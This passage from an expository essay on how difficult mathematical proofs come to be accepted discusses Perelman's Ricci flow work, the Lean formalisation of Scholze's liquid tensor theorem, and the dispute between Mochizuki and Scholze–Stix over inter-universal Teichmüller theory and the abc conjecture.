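so the sphere stays round and vanishes at time r₀²/4. A smaller sphere is more strongly curved and vanishes sooner. The flow tends to even out irregularities, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Hamilton proved that if the Ricci curvature is positive everywhere at the start, the space becomes rounder and rounder as it shrinks. If it is also a space in which every loop can shrink to a point, it must therefore have been a sphere.

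On other spaces, the flow can break down. One example is a dumbbell with two large ends and a thin neck. The neck is strongly curved around its narrow direction, so it can pinch off while the ends are still large, and then the equation no longer makes sense. Hamilton's remedy, called surgery, was to stop the flow just before the pinch, cut the neck, close each cut with a rounded cap and restart the flow on the pieces. For this to work, he had to be sure that the trouble spots look like necks or other shapes he could handle, and that only finitely many surgeries would be needed in any finite time.

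Perelman, who worked in St Petersburg, posted three preprints between November 2002 and July 2003, of 39, 22 and 7 pages. In the first he introduced a quantity he called entropy, which never decreases during the flow. He used it to rule out the kind of collapse that had blocked Hamilton, and could then describe every region where the curvature becomes very large. In the second he showed that any finite stretch of time needs only finitely many surgeries. In the third he showed that if every loop in the original space can shrink, all the pieces disappear after a finite time. Running the process backwards then shows that the original space was a sphere, because the pieces that disappear are spheres and joining spheres at the cuts gives another sphere.

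The preprints were very terse. Perelman never submitted them to a journal, and neither the title nor the abstract of the first one mentions Poincaré. He was trying to prove a conjecture of Thurston's that describes all finite three-dimensional spaces and includes Poincaré's conjecture as a special case.

### How readers filled in the details

In April 2003 Perelman lectured on his proof in the United States, including at MIT and Stony Brook, and answered questions at length. He then went home and gradually withdrew, and as a result much of the later work on the proof had to start from his papers.

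Perelman's readers had several advantages. Specialists had worked on Ricci flow for twenty years, so they knew which obstacles he had to overcome and could tell that the first preprint removed one of them. They could also use his theorem on collapse straight away, whether or not the rest of the proof was correct. In 2003 Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi gave a different argument for the step in the third preprint.

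Three pairs of authors worked out the details of Perelman's proof. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes online in 2003 and released a full version in May 2006. They reported incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in his preprints, all of which they could repair with his own methods. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account in June 2006. They wrote that they had replaced several of Perelman's key arguments with their own because they could not understand the originals. They later had to acknowledge that they had used an argument from Kleiner and Lott's notes without credit. John Morgan and Gang Tian concentrated on the Poincaré conjecture, releasing their account in July 2006 and later publishing it as a book.

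Each account of Perelman's proof runs to hundreds of pages, while his preprints total fewer than seventy. Most of the added length fills in steps that Perelman left to the reader. By August 2006 specialists were confident enough in the proof for the International Mathematical Union to award him a Fields Medal, which he declined.

The expositions were not perfect either. In 2015 Morgan and Tian published a correction to one section of their book after Abbas Bahri pointed out a mistake. The mistake didn't put the theorem in doubt, because by then other written versions existed and many people could judge whether the repair worked.

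### Why Scholze doubted his own proof

Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn and one of the main critics of Mochizuki's proof, had been working with Dustin Clausen on a replacement for topological spaces, the standard way to describe continuity. Topological spaces combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can be given the usual idea of closeness, or one in which every number stands apart from all the others. Sending each number in the second version to itself in the first is a continuous map that matches the two exactly. In ordinary algebra such a match would make them equivalent, but here they are not.

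Clausen and Scholze's condensed sets fix this. In their theory, the difference between the two copies is itself an object, with only one point but further structure. They describe spaces using dust-like sets, such as the set of all infinite strings of decimal digits. Gluing together strings that stand for the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, gives the interval from 0 to 1.

To replace topological spaces everywhere, condensed sets also had to work for the analysis of real numbers. This depended on a theorem about objects called liquid vector spaces. The theorem implies that certain objects fit together only in the obvious way. On 5 December 2020, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze challenged people to formalise the theorem's proof.

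He gave unusually frank reasons. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were learning condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this argument. Anyone who used the theorem would probably do so without checking the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He thought it might be his most important theorem so far, so he wanted to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it was correct.

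He also worried that he could persuade people with wrong arguments. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in the selection exams for the mathematical olympiad. Later, some top mathematicians approved his proof of another important conjecture before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake. Their approval shows that the usual way of checking a proof can fail even when the readers are experts and can question the author freely.

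### The liquid tensor experiment

Johan Commelin, then at the University of Freiburg, led the formalisation. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important before he committed to it. Commelin (2021) reported in *liquid tensor experiment* that by 20 January 2021 he, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had stated the theorem in Lean. He divided the remaining work into two parts that people could work on independently.

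Commelin and Patrick Massot also edited and expanded Scholze's lecture notes into a blueprint, a readable version of the proof detailed enough to formalise from. By June 2021 the group had checked the part of the argument that Scholze had been unsure about. The rest was less doubtful but needed a lot of background that Mathlib did not yet have. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) records that they finished at 15:46:13 on 14 July 2022.

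Scholze's proof was correct apart from small slips. In an interview on Buzzard's blog in June 2021, he said that one of them had made him sweat for a day. He had overlooked that a set of values may not reach its lower limit. For example, the fractions ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on get as close to zero as one likes, but none of them is zero. The repair was minor, but he said this was just the kind of oversight he had been worried about.

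He also learned something about the proof itself. For a number p less than 1, the theorem measures size in a way that isn't convex. If p is ½, for instance, the size of a pair of numbers (x, y) is √|x| + √|y|. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), has size

> √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41.

The set of pairs of size at most 1 therefore caves in between its tips like a four-pointed star, and many standard methods of analysis don't work on such a set. Scholze's proof avoids it by replacing real numbers with expansions similar to decimals, except that any whole number can be a digit. The size of an expansion is the sum of its digits' absolute values, each multiplied by a fixed weight for its position, and this measure of size is convex.

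Scholze said in the same interview that when he issued the challenge, he did not understand why his argument worked or why it needed the detour. During the formalisation the group had to prove a lemma from convex geometry, which made him realise that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. Commelin also found a way to avoid an advanced ingredient from topology. People had these ideas while breaking the proof into pieces small enough to formalise, and Lean only checked the steps.

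This argument has probably reached fewer people than the other two, mainly those who formalised it. But newcomers can now learn it from the blueprint and look up any step they doubt in the Lean code.

### Do the same conditions recur?

Three successes can't show that these proofs spread because other people could use early partial results, their authors answered questions, and independent readers rewrote the arguments. The same conditions may be just as common among proofs that failed.

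Early partial results clearly helped only with Perelman's proof. De Branges's computer check settled 24 new coefficients, but it mainly encouraged de Branges himself, and nobody else seems to have used it in further work. Scholze wrote in his challenge that the theorem had no real applications yet, but people were already studying its field, which gave them a reason to care whether it was true.

All three authors answered questions, but so have mathematicians whose proofs were wrong, including Scholze when he persuaded those experts. De Branges was also willing to explain his work on the Riemann hypothesis and asked Nikolski several times to assemble a team, but an author's willingness to explain helps only if others want to ask.

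The contrast between de Branges's two claims is more useful, because the author and his style were much the same in both. His 1984 proof established Milin's own conjecture using Loewner's method, which the members of the Leningrad seminar already knew, so they could restate the proof without his theory. His readers in 2004 would have had to learn the theory first. Perelman's readers already knew Ricci flow, and Scholze had told the Lean community that his argument mostly used undergraduate mathematics. It seems to matter a great deal whether competent readers already know most of the concepts and methods in a proof. They can judge this condition, unlike the others, before anyone knows whether the proof is right.

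Other mathematicians independently rewrote the proof in all three cases, but this is partly the same thing as success, since a reader who can restate a proof in her own way has already understood it. Correct proofs are also easier to rewrite than wrong ones. Observers can see early on whether anyone has started. Emelyanov had his own version within weeks, Commelin's group had a formal statement within seven weeks, and Kleiner and Lott were posting notes within a year. The absence of such attempts tells us little about whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians left Mason's quasithin manuscript alone for years because they assumed it was right, and they left de Branges's 121 pages alone because they assumed the proof was wrong.

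## The abc conjecture and inter-universal Teichmüller theory

In August 2012, Mochizuki posted four papers on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) that he says prove the abc conjecture. They rely on ideas that he had developed over two decades at Kyoto University and that few other mathematicians had studied. So his readers, unlike the first readers of de Branges, Perelman and Scholze, did not already know most of the concepts they needed. The conjecture is much easier to explain than the theory.

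### The conjecture

The radical of a whole number, written rad, is the product of the different primes that divide it. Since 72 = 2³ × 3², its radical is 2 × 3 = 6. The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c:

For every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

Usually the radical is much larger than c. For 5 + 7 = 12, it is 210. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the product abc is 72, so the radical is 6, which is less than 9. The quality of a triple is log c divided by log rad(abc), and here it is about 1.23. A more extreme example is

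> 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵.

Here c is 6,436,343 and the radical is only 2 × 3 × 109 × 23 = 15,042, so the quality is about 1.63. The conjecture means that for any threshold above 1, even 1.001, only finitely many triples have a higher quality.

Without the ε the statement would be false, as the triples 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ show. The number 9ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8, but its radical contains the factor 2 only once, so its radical is at most (9ⁿ − 1)/4. Including the factor 3 from 9ⁿ, the radical of the whole triple is at most ¾(9ⁿ − 1), which is less than c. This gives infinitely many triples with a quality above 1. But the argument only shows that c exceeds the radical by a factor of about 4/3, and for large numbers even a tiny power of the radical is bigger than that.

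In *Fukugen*, an essay supporting IUT, Fesenko (2016) quotes the number theorist Michel Waldschmidt, who describes the conjecture as a tension between addition and multiplication. If large powers of small primes divide a and b, then a + b tends to have large prime factors that occur only to small powers.

### What would follow from a proof

A proof would give a new approach to Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor. The radical of xⁿyⁿzⁿ is the same as that of xyz, so it is less than z³. Another way to state the abc conjecture is that for each ε there is a constant κ such that c is at most κ × rad(abc)^(1+ε). Taking ε = 1 gives

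> zⁿ < κz⁶.

Since z is at least 2, this is impossible once n is large enough. If κ were 1, only exponents up to 5 would be left, and mathematicians had proved those cases by 1825. But the conjecture is only that some κ exists. Fesenko points out that a full proof of Fermat's theorem along these lines would need an explicit bound.

Mochizuki tries to prove the abc conjecture indirectly, through a version of Szpiro's conjecture about elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. The discriminant of this curve is −16(4A³ + 27B²). Once the equation has been simplified as far as possible, the primes that divide the discriminant are called bad. For many curves, the conductor is the product of the bad primes. Szpiro conjectured that, for any ε > 0, the discriminant is at most a constant times the conductor to the power 6 + ε.

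To connect the two conjectures, take a triple with a + b = c and form the curve

> y² = x(x − a)(x + b).

The right-hand side is zero at 0, a and −b. These three numbers differ from one another by a, b and c, which makes the discriminant 16(abc)². The bad primes are those that divide abc, except perhaps for 2, so the conductor is roughly rad(abc). If a and b are about as large as c, then (abc)² is about c⁶, and taking sixth roots turns Szpiro's inequality into the abc inequality. For these curves, this explains the number 6, which Fesenko calls "somewhat inscrutable". If a is much smaller than c, the argument gives a weaker result, and deriving the abc inequality requires a stronger version of Szpiro's conjecture that also covers larger number systems. According to Fesenko, IUT proves the stronger version. That version would also imply the Mordell conjecture, which Gerd Faltings proved by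 other means in 1983. It follows from the Mordell conjecture, for example, that y² = x⁵ + 1 has only finitely many solutions in fractions.

### Recovering addition from symmetries

Mochizuki's idea is to separate addition from multiplication and measure how far they can be separated. The theory is named by analogy with the work of Oswald Teichmüller, who studied how surfaces change when stretched in one direction but not the other. In IUT, the two operations take the place of the two directions. The theory is "inter-universal" because it compares separate copies of ordinary arithmetic, with no map between them that respects both addition and multiplication.

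To get addition back, Mochizuki uses anabelian geometry, a subject in which he was already a leading figure. In the system of numbers r + s√2, where r and s are fractions, replacing √2 with −√2 everywhere preserves sums and products, so it is a symmetry of the system. A number field is a system like this one, obtained from the fractions by adding roots of equations. Its absolute Galois group consists of the symmetries of the system of all algebraic numbers that leave every number in the field unchanged.

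This group's only operation is to carry out one symmetry after another. Yet number theorists have proved that if two number fields have the same absolute Galois group, the fields are the same, including both addition and multiplication. Alexander Grothendieck conjectured something similar for certain curves, and Mochizuki proved it in 1995. In 2008 he found a step-by-step procedure for reconstructing a number field from a group that belongs to a curve over it. Other mathematicians accept this earlier work. The procedure matters for IUT because such a group can be carried across a link that respects multiplication but not addition, and the procedure can then rebuild the addition on the other side.

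### A model with powers

In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) explains the plan with a simple model. He takes two copies of the whole numbers, leaving out zero, and matches each number x in one copy with its power x^N in the other. If N is 3, then 2 corresponds to 8, 3 to 27 and 6 to 216. The matching preserves multiplication, since 8 × 27 = 216, but not addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 corresponds to 125, whereas 8 + 27 = 35. Mochizuki describes this as gluing two rings together along their multiplication (a ring is a system in which one can add and multiply). He labels the copies † and ‡ because without labels the gluing would appear to make 2 equal to 8.

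The difficulty is to describe addition in one copy using only what the two copies share. Mochizuki writes that in general this looks hopeless, even for the whole numbers. It becomes possible in some cases if one accepts a loss of precision. The numbers 125 and 35 differ by 90, which is a multiple of 3. In fact,

> (x + y)³ − (x³ + y³) = 3xy(x + y),

so if one keeps only the remainders after division by 3, addition carries over as well. The same thing happens for every prime N. IUT is meant to do something comparable for elliptic curves, with a different kind of imprecision.

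The model also shows how a bound could result. The height of a whole number x is log |x|, and raising x to the power N multiplies its height h by N. Suppose one could show that the height nevertheless stays the same, up to an error of at most C. Then

> N·h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1).

If N is 15 and C is 28, the height can be at most 2, because a height of 3 would require 45 to be at most 31.

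No such C exists for the whole numbers themselves, because log |x| can be arbitrarily large. Elliptic curves can also have arbitrarily large heights, so in IUT the error must depend on the curve. If it depends mainly on the conductor, the result is a bound on the discriminant in terms of the conductor, as in Szpiro's conjecture. The model therefore illustrates the last step of the argument but is not evidence for the inequality N·h ≤ h + C, which Mochizuki has to establish in the theory itself.

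### The parts of the theory

The main parts of the model have counterparts in IUT:

| Model | IUT |
|---|---|
| A copy of the whole numbers | A Hodge theatre |
| Matching x with x^N | The theta-link |
| The number x | The q-pilot |
| Its power x^N | The theta-pilot |
| Keeping only remainders | Allowing indeterminacies |

In *Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory III*, Mochizuki (2018) describes a Hodge theatre as a miniature model of the ordinary arithmetic surrounding an elliptic curve. To build one, he chooses a curve and a prime number l of at least 5. At each bad prime p, the curve has a parameter q that is divisible by p as many times as the discriminant is. The q-pilot combines these parameters (strictly, certain roots of them). The theta-pilot combines their powers q, q⁴, q⁹, ..., up to the exponent ((l − 1)/2)². It is named after the theta function, a kind of infinite series, whose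 values give these powers.

The theta-link glues two theatres so that the theta-pilot of one corresponds to the q-pilot of the other. Mochizuki averages over the different exponents, and this average takes the place of N. If l is 13, the exponents are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, and their average is about 15.

The theta-link carries over only multiplicative information. Mochizuki therefore also uses a log-link, based on the rule that log(xy) = log x + log y, to turn some of the multiplication into addition. Defining the logarithm takes both addition and multiplication, but the theta-link preserves only multiplication, so the order of the links matters. He arranges the theatres in a grid, with log-links running up the columns and theta-links running across. He then looks for data that stay the same all the way up a column, and the groups from anabelian geometry have this property.

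Mochizuki uses these data to construct the multiradial representation, a description of the theta-pilot that also makes sense in the other theatre. Fesenko notes that Mochizuki has compared the arrangement to a wheel, with the theatres as the spokes and the shared data as the hub. Mochizuki lists three indeterminacies, or ways in which the description fails to determine the theta-pilot exactly. First, one can permute the labels of the powers and apply symmetries to the groups. Second, one can change certain numbers by factors that the theta-link does not detect. Third, the log-links give only a region that contains the right data, which leads to an upper bound instead of an exact value.

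These indeterminacies must not be too large, or the final bound will be useless. With l = 13 there are seven labels, from 0 to 6. If each of the seven places could hold any label, there would be 7⁷ = 823,543 possibilities. Mochizuki found that this kind of freedom made his estimates too weak, so he uses a nested series of sets, {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, which reduces the number of possibilities to 7! = 5,040.

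According to Theorem 3.11 of the third paper, an algorithm constructs the multiradial representation from the shared data, up to the three indeterminacies, and the result is compatible with both kinds of link.

### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

Corollary 3.12 compares the sizes of the two pilots. One whole number in p² is a multiple of p², so the set of these multiples has volume 1/p² and log-volume −2 log p. The more often p divides a number, the smaller the volume of its multiples. The log-volume of the q-pilot is a negative number, which Mochizuki writes as −|log(q)|. To measure the theta-pilot, he takes all the images that the indeterminacies allow, combines them into one region and enlarges it slightly to a more convenient shape, its hull. The log-volume of the hull is −|log(Θ)|. The corollary states that this is a finite number and that

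> −|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

Write h for |log(q)|, which is essentially the logarithm of the discriminant on a different scale. Without any indeterminacies, the log-volume of the theta-pilot would be −N·h, which is much less than −h. The corollary therefore means that the indeterminacies and the hull enlarge the region enough to make up the difference. In the fourth paper, Mochizuki estimates how much they can add. If this is at most C, then

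> −h ≤ −|log(Θ)| ≤ −N·h + C,

and rearranging gives N·h ≤ h + C, as in the model.

Mochizuki divides the proof of the corollary into twelve steps. The first ten mainly review what he has already established, and the inequality appears in the eleventh. He argues that because the theta-link matches the theta-pilot with the q-pilot, one can find the q-pilot's log-volume in two ways. Measuring it directly gives −h. One can also start from the theta-pilot, use Theorem 3.11 to express it in terms of the q-pilot's own theatre, and measure the resulting region, which gives only an upper bound because the region covers all the possible images. He calls the two calculations "tautologically equivalent", and if they are, the upper bound can't be lower than −h.

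He also offers what he calls a very rough toy model. Suppose a symbol ∗ stands for 1 in one copy of the real numbers and for 3 in another. Without labels to tell the copies apart, the two assignments contradict each other. But if the second assignment says only that ∗ is 2 ± 1, meaning either 1 or 3, both can hold in a single copy because the first is a special case of the second.

In the toy model this works because Mochizuki chose a set that contains 1. In IUT he can't choose the indeterminacies to suit the conclusion, so Theorem 3.11 has to guarantee that the possible images of the theta-pilot relate to the q-pilot in the right way. Critics deny that it does. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that many members of a group trying to formalise the theory are also unsure how the two calculations are equivalent.

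Mochizuki himself remarks that if the same argument worked for higher powers of the theta-pilot, it would give sharper inequalities, which he says are false. He says the argument depends on special properties of the theta function, from a 2009 paper, that do not extend to higher powers in any evident way. So although he writes that the corollary follows "essentially formally", its proof can't be purely formal. A reader has to find where the proof uses those properties and check that they are enough.

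### Why the papers are hard to read

The third paper runs to more than 150 pages, and its first definition, of the log-link, takes up about four pages. The decisive step in the proof of Corollary 3.12 takes about two pages and comes after nearly 140 pages of other material. In his 2026 report, Mochizuki lists seventeen earlier papers on which the theory depends, one of them over 200 pages long. A reader must also learn terms such as "Frobenioid", "mono-theta environment" and "alien arithmetic holomorphic structure", which means the addition and multiplication of the theatre on the other side of a theta-link.

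Readers of IUT also have little to encourage them along the way, because it does not seem to offer any intermediate result about whole numbers that an outsider could test first. Mochizuki accepts this. By contrast, specialists could use the first part of Perelman's work before they had checked the rest.

He thinks the main obstacles are habit and background. In his 2026 report, he writes that many mathematicians are unfamiliar with the algorithmic thinking that is fundamental to IUT. Number theorists usually take a number field as given and use any of its properties they need. In IUT, it matters which data a construction starts from, because only a construction that uses shared data makes sense on both sides of a theta-link. A reader who implicitly uses the addition in one theatre has lost track of what the two sides share. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller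 Theory*, Mochizuki (2021) estimates that learning the theory properly takes between half a year and two or three years, and he considers a week of discussions far too short. He also says that his critics treat different copies of the same object as redundant, and that this produces a contradiction that is not in the theory.

Mochizuki nevertheless maintains that the logic of the disputed part is very simple. He says this leads to a vicious circle in which people find it inconceivable that such simple logic could prove the abc conjecture, so they want a clear summary before they spend years studying the papers. He replies that they must study the papers to understand the logic.

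An unfamiliar point of view explains why the papers take so long to read, but not so easily why some people who spent years on them remain unconvinced. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by someone who visited Mochizuki several times, attended conferences on IUT and eventually sided with the critics. Mochizuki could answer that this person never fully understood the theory, but nobody can test that explanation if agreement is the only sign of understanding.

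The Reciprocity Project blames the method itself. It compares the labels on the two copies to a Mathematica command that stops the program from evaluating an expression. Under such a command, one can write 2 + 2 = 5 and the program will not report that it is false. The Reciprocity Project also considers this contrary to the spirit of number theory, where one can normally calculate examples.

The comparison describes the danger at the end of the argument better than it describes the gluing. Matching 2 in one copy with 8 in another involves no falsehood, and mathematicians often glue objects together along part of their structure. At the end of the argument, however, the log-volumes of both pilots have to be real numbers on the same scale. This requires removing the labels, and the proof of Corollary 3.12 has to show that one can do so without creating a contradiction or making the inequality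 trivial.

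## The objection by Scholze and Stix, and the replies

Peter Scholze and the Frankfurt number theorist Jakob Stix think that Mochizuki's proof fails at the point where it measures the two pilots on a single scale. In March 2018 they spent five days in Kyoto discussing IUT with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In a ten-page note written afterwards, *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they conclude that there is no proof and that small changes will not rescue the strategy.

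Before Scholze and Stix, critics had not named a definite mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) quotes Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who had said in December 2017 that mathematicians were reluctant to claim there was a problem because they couldn't point to one. Scholze and Stix pointed to the eleventh step in the proof of Corollary 3.12.

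### The simplifications

Scholze and Stix begin by replacing each Hodge theatre with the elliptic curve it comes from. They justify this with Mochizuki's own results, which show that one can reconstruct either from the other. All the theatres come from the same curve, so Scholze and Stix match each object with its identical copy. Mochizuki instead uses all possible matches between certain copies at once. Scholze and Stix write that they spent a lot of time asking why one match was not enough, and that his explanation did not convince them.

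They also could not find where the proof needs anabelian geometry. They argue that if the group determines the curve, working with the group gives no more freedom than working with the curve.

Scholze and Stix expected the complaint that these simplifications remove all the interesting mathematics. They answer that Mochizuki agreed to some of them, that the others don't affect their point, and that the problem would remain even with every detail restored. They do not prove this last claim, and Mochizuki has criticised them ever since for not doing so. They also remark that under their simplifications Theorem 3.11 "does not become false, but trivial".

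### Eight copies of the real numbers

If l = 7, then j can be 1, 2 or 3, and the theta-pilot consists of q, q⁴ and q⁹, while the q-pilot is just q. The theta-link can match them because it discards what these numbers are and keeps only how they multiply. The powers of q⁹ are q⁹, q¹⁸, q²⁷ and so on. Without the information that q⁹ is itself a power of q, this list can't be told apart from q, q², q³ and so on, since each consists of one element and its powers. Scholze and Stix call the original numbers a concrete pilot, and what is left once this information is discarded an abstract pilot.

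The size of an abstract pilot is a point on a line that has a zero and a positive direction but no marked unit. To turn the point into a number, one must choose which point counts as 1. In Kyoto, Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all such lines in the argument. For l = 7, the diagram has eight copies of the real numbers: two for the abstract pilots, four for the concrete pilots (three on the theta side and one on the q side), and one for each of the two theatres.

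Let h be the size of q. The concrete pilots on the theta side have sizes h, 4h and 9h, but both abstract pilots have size h in their natural unit. To make the abstract theta-pilot record the true size of q⁹, one must therefore rescale its line by a factor of 9. A length of 1 then becomes 9 after a full trip round the diagram, from the theta side across the link to the q side and back through the ordinary real numbers. This means the scalings are inconsistent, like exchange rates that let someone change money through several currencies and come home with nine times the original sum.

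Mochizuki wanted to put the factors j² somewhere on the theta side. Scholze and Stix accept that averaging might reconcile the factors 1, 4 and 9, but the average is 14/3, and going round the diagram should multiply a length by 1. They conclude that all the copies can agree only if the factors are left out.

### What the factors do to the inequality

Corollary 3.12 becomes a bound once one estimates the volume of the theta-pilot's region. In Scholze and Stix's approximation, the estimate for each j is an allowance for the indeterminacies minus the size of the pilot. Let d measure how complicated the number field is (the full theorem adds the conductor to it). For l = 7 the figures are:

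| j | Allowance | Size with the factor j² | Size without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | h | h |
| 2 | 2d | 4h | h |
| 3 | 3d | 9h | h |
| Average | 2d | 14h/3 | h |

With the factors, the corollary gives

> −h ≤ 2d − (14/3)h, and therefore h ≤ (6/11)d.

This is a real restriction. If d is 10, for example, h can't be 30, because −30 is not less than or equal to 20 − 140 = −120. Without the factors, the corollary gives

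> −h ≤ 2d − h, and therefore 0 ≤ 2d.

Every curve satisfies this, so it gives no information about h. For larger l the difference is much greater, because the average factor is l(l + 1)/12, which is more than 850 when l is 101.

On the last day in Kyoto, Mochizuki answered that the diagram does fit together once one allows for the indeterminacies, which blur the sizes. Scholze and Stix reply that the blurring would then have to cover a factor of about l², which would make the inequality useless. In the small case, the blurring would have to stretch from −(14/3)h to −h, a distance of (11/3)h, but Mochizuki allows only 2d. If he can prove that 2d always covers this distance, then h can't be large compared with d, which is the theorem he wants. His proof therefore has to show why 2d must be enough, because knowing only that some large enough blurring would cover the distance doesn't limit h.

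### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, says that no such loop occurs in his proof. He says he uses the multiradial representation from Theorem 3.11 to put both pilots into a single container, which requires accepting the indeterminacies, rather than matching up copies of the real numbers one by one. The container has only one measure of volume, so there are no conversion factors to reconcile. He adds that the first draft of the note never mentioned the multiradial representation, although it is central to the argument.

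Scholze and Stix mentioned it in a later version of their manuscript, but Mochizuki was not satisfied. In his second reply, *Comments on the Manuscript (2018-08 Version) by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2018), he rejects the assumption that any two of the copies differ by a fixed factor. He accepts this for abstract pilots, but says that once the indeterminacies enter, the volume of a region depends on its shape.

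For example, a square with sides of 1 and a rectangle 4 wide and ¼ high both have area 1. Suppose each has its lower-left corner at the origin, and we combine it with the copy made by swapping the horizontal and vertical directions. Counting any overlap once, the combined area is still 1 for the square but about 1.94 for the rectangle, so no single factor converts the old areas into the new ones. This is a fair objection to treating the whole problem as a choice of units, but it does not show how large the region in IUT is.

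Mochizuki's *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15 – 20, 2018* (2019) explains at greater length why he keeps the copies apart. Forgetting part of a structure can sometimes create a symmetry. For example, the numbers 0 and 1 can be swapped only if one forgets their order. IUT needs a similar symmetry between the two sides of the theta-link. Mochizuki gets it by forgetting how certain groups and numbers on each side arose from ordinary arithmetic, which produces two of the indeterminacies.

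The obvious match between the two sides sends q⁴ to q⁴, whereas the theta-link sends it to q. According to Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix avoid this conflict by treating the powers of q as if they were unrelated to the rest of the number system. But the algorithms of Theorem 3.11 require both to belong to the same number system, so in his view the algorithms don't apply to the simplified version.

He compares the mistake to a possible one about complex numbers. In the usual plane, multiplying by i is a quarter turn, which takes the point (1, 0) to (0, 1). Under a different rule, it could take (1, 0) to (0, ½). With either rule, the plane is a copy of the complex numbers. But if the points stay where they are and only the rule changes, the number x + iy becomes x + 2iy, and circles turn into ellipses. Someone who identifies both copies with the standard one will see no difference between them,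 and so will miss the stretching they wanted to measure.

The shortest version of his reply uses two positive numbers, A and B, with A = 2B, which represents the theta-link. Suppose someone proves that 2A ≤ 2B + 1, which represents Theorem 3.11. Since 2B = A, this gives A ≤ 1, the kind of bound sought in IUT. A critic who also assumes that A = B will conclude that both numbers are zero, which contradicts their being positive, but only the extra assumption causes the contradiction.

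This makes his complaint clear, but it also shows that he needs Theorem 3.11 to imply the inequality 2A ≤ 2B + 1. Given that A = 2B, this inequality is equivalent to A ≤ 1, so proving it proves the bound. Scholze and Stix do not dispute Theorem 3.11, but they deny that it has any such consequence. The labels therefore matter only if keeping them lets one derive an inequality between the sizes.

Mochizuki later put the same point in terms of the logical word "and". The theta-link makes one abstract object both the theta-pilot of the first theatre and the q-pilot of the second. Theorem 3.11 is meant to weaken the first half of this statement, so that the object is one of a range of possible images that also make sense in the second theatre. Weakening half of a true "and" statement leaves it true, so the comparison of sizes should follow. Mochizuki says that critics who merge the theatres replace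 "and" with "or", and that no comparison follows from an "or". His logic is sound, but readers still need to see why the weakened statement about the theta-pilot applies to the same object, measured on the same scale, as the statement about the q-pilot.

In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) says that Scholze and Stix have never proved that their simplified version has any logical connection with IUT. If we declared that 2 and 3 were the same number, he writes, then 1 + 2 = 3 would become 1 + 3 = 3, but this would not reveal a defect in addition. He adds that the failure of one argument does not mean that every other argument fails. He also says that Scholze and Stix have refused his offers of further discussion.

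He is right that they have not proved it, but an author who claims a theorem has to justify each step, even if a reader who questions it has not proved that it fails.

### What other readers concluded

The mathematician David Roberts thinks the labels are a distraction. In a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), he compares using them to two people each writing their names on their own copy of the complex numbers in case something goes wrong. He thinks Mochizuki needs only an ordinary mathematical diagram, in which the same object can appear at several places and the arrows record how the places are related.

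Roberts also objects to Mochizuki's talk of "∈-loops", which sounds like a concern about sets that contain themselves. Number theory works equally well whether or not the axioms allow such sets, so he considers this talk a sign that something has gone wrong. In his 2025 report, Mochizuki comes closer to this view than one might expect. He says that the loops are only a philosophical comparison, that IUT involves no paradoxes, and that the labels are just the positions of the theatres in the grid. If the labels are as ordinary as both men say, they can't explain by themselves why the inequality holds. But Roberts's comparison leaves out the difficult part, because two people's copies of the complex numbers match perfectly, while the theta-link matches q⁹ with q.

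James Douglas Boyd, who writes about science, was in contact with Mochizuki for much of 2023 to 2025 and published an analysis after interviewing him. He came to agree with Scholze and Stix. In a comment on Woit's post, he says that IUT treats a collection of primes as if it were all the primes, and uses labels to hide the contradiction. He compares this to putting the two halves of a faulty line of code on separate computers so that neither reports an error. He says he has nothing firmer to say about the abc conjecture than Scholze and Stix, but he thinks some of the anabelian geometry in the papers could be valuable without the claimed proof.

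In his 2025 report, Mochizuki largely attacks this analysis. He says that one can't separate the anabelian geometry from the proof because they are the same mathematics. He also accuses Boyd of misreporting the objection, and that accusation is reasonable. Boyd wrote that Scholze and Stix had derived a contradiction from the grid of theatres itself. The inconsistency they describe in their note is in the identifications of the real numbers, not in the grid, and they conclude that the corollary has no content.

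Mochizuki's supporters read the same documents and reach the opposite conclusion. Mochizuki reports that he and Hoshi, who took part in the Kyoto discussions, agreed afterwards that their visitors had misunderstood the theory. He also reports that Emmanuel Lepage, an anabelian geometer in Paris, studied IUT and saw no mathematical reason to reject it. Woit's *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (2018) links to an updated account of the dispute by Ivan Fesenko and an FAQ by Go Yamashita, both of whom defend the theory. Woit, who says he is not an expert, thought Mochizuki's own reply did not effectively answer the objection.

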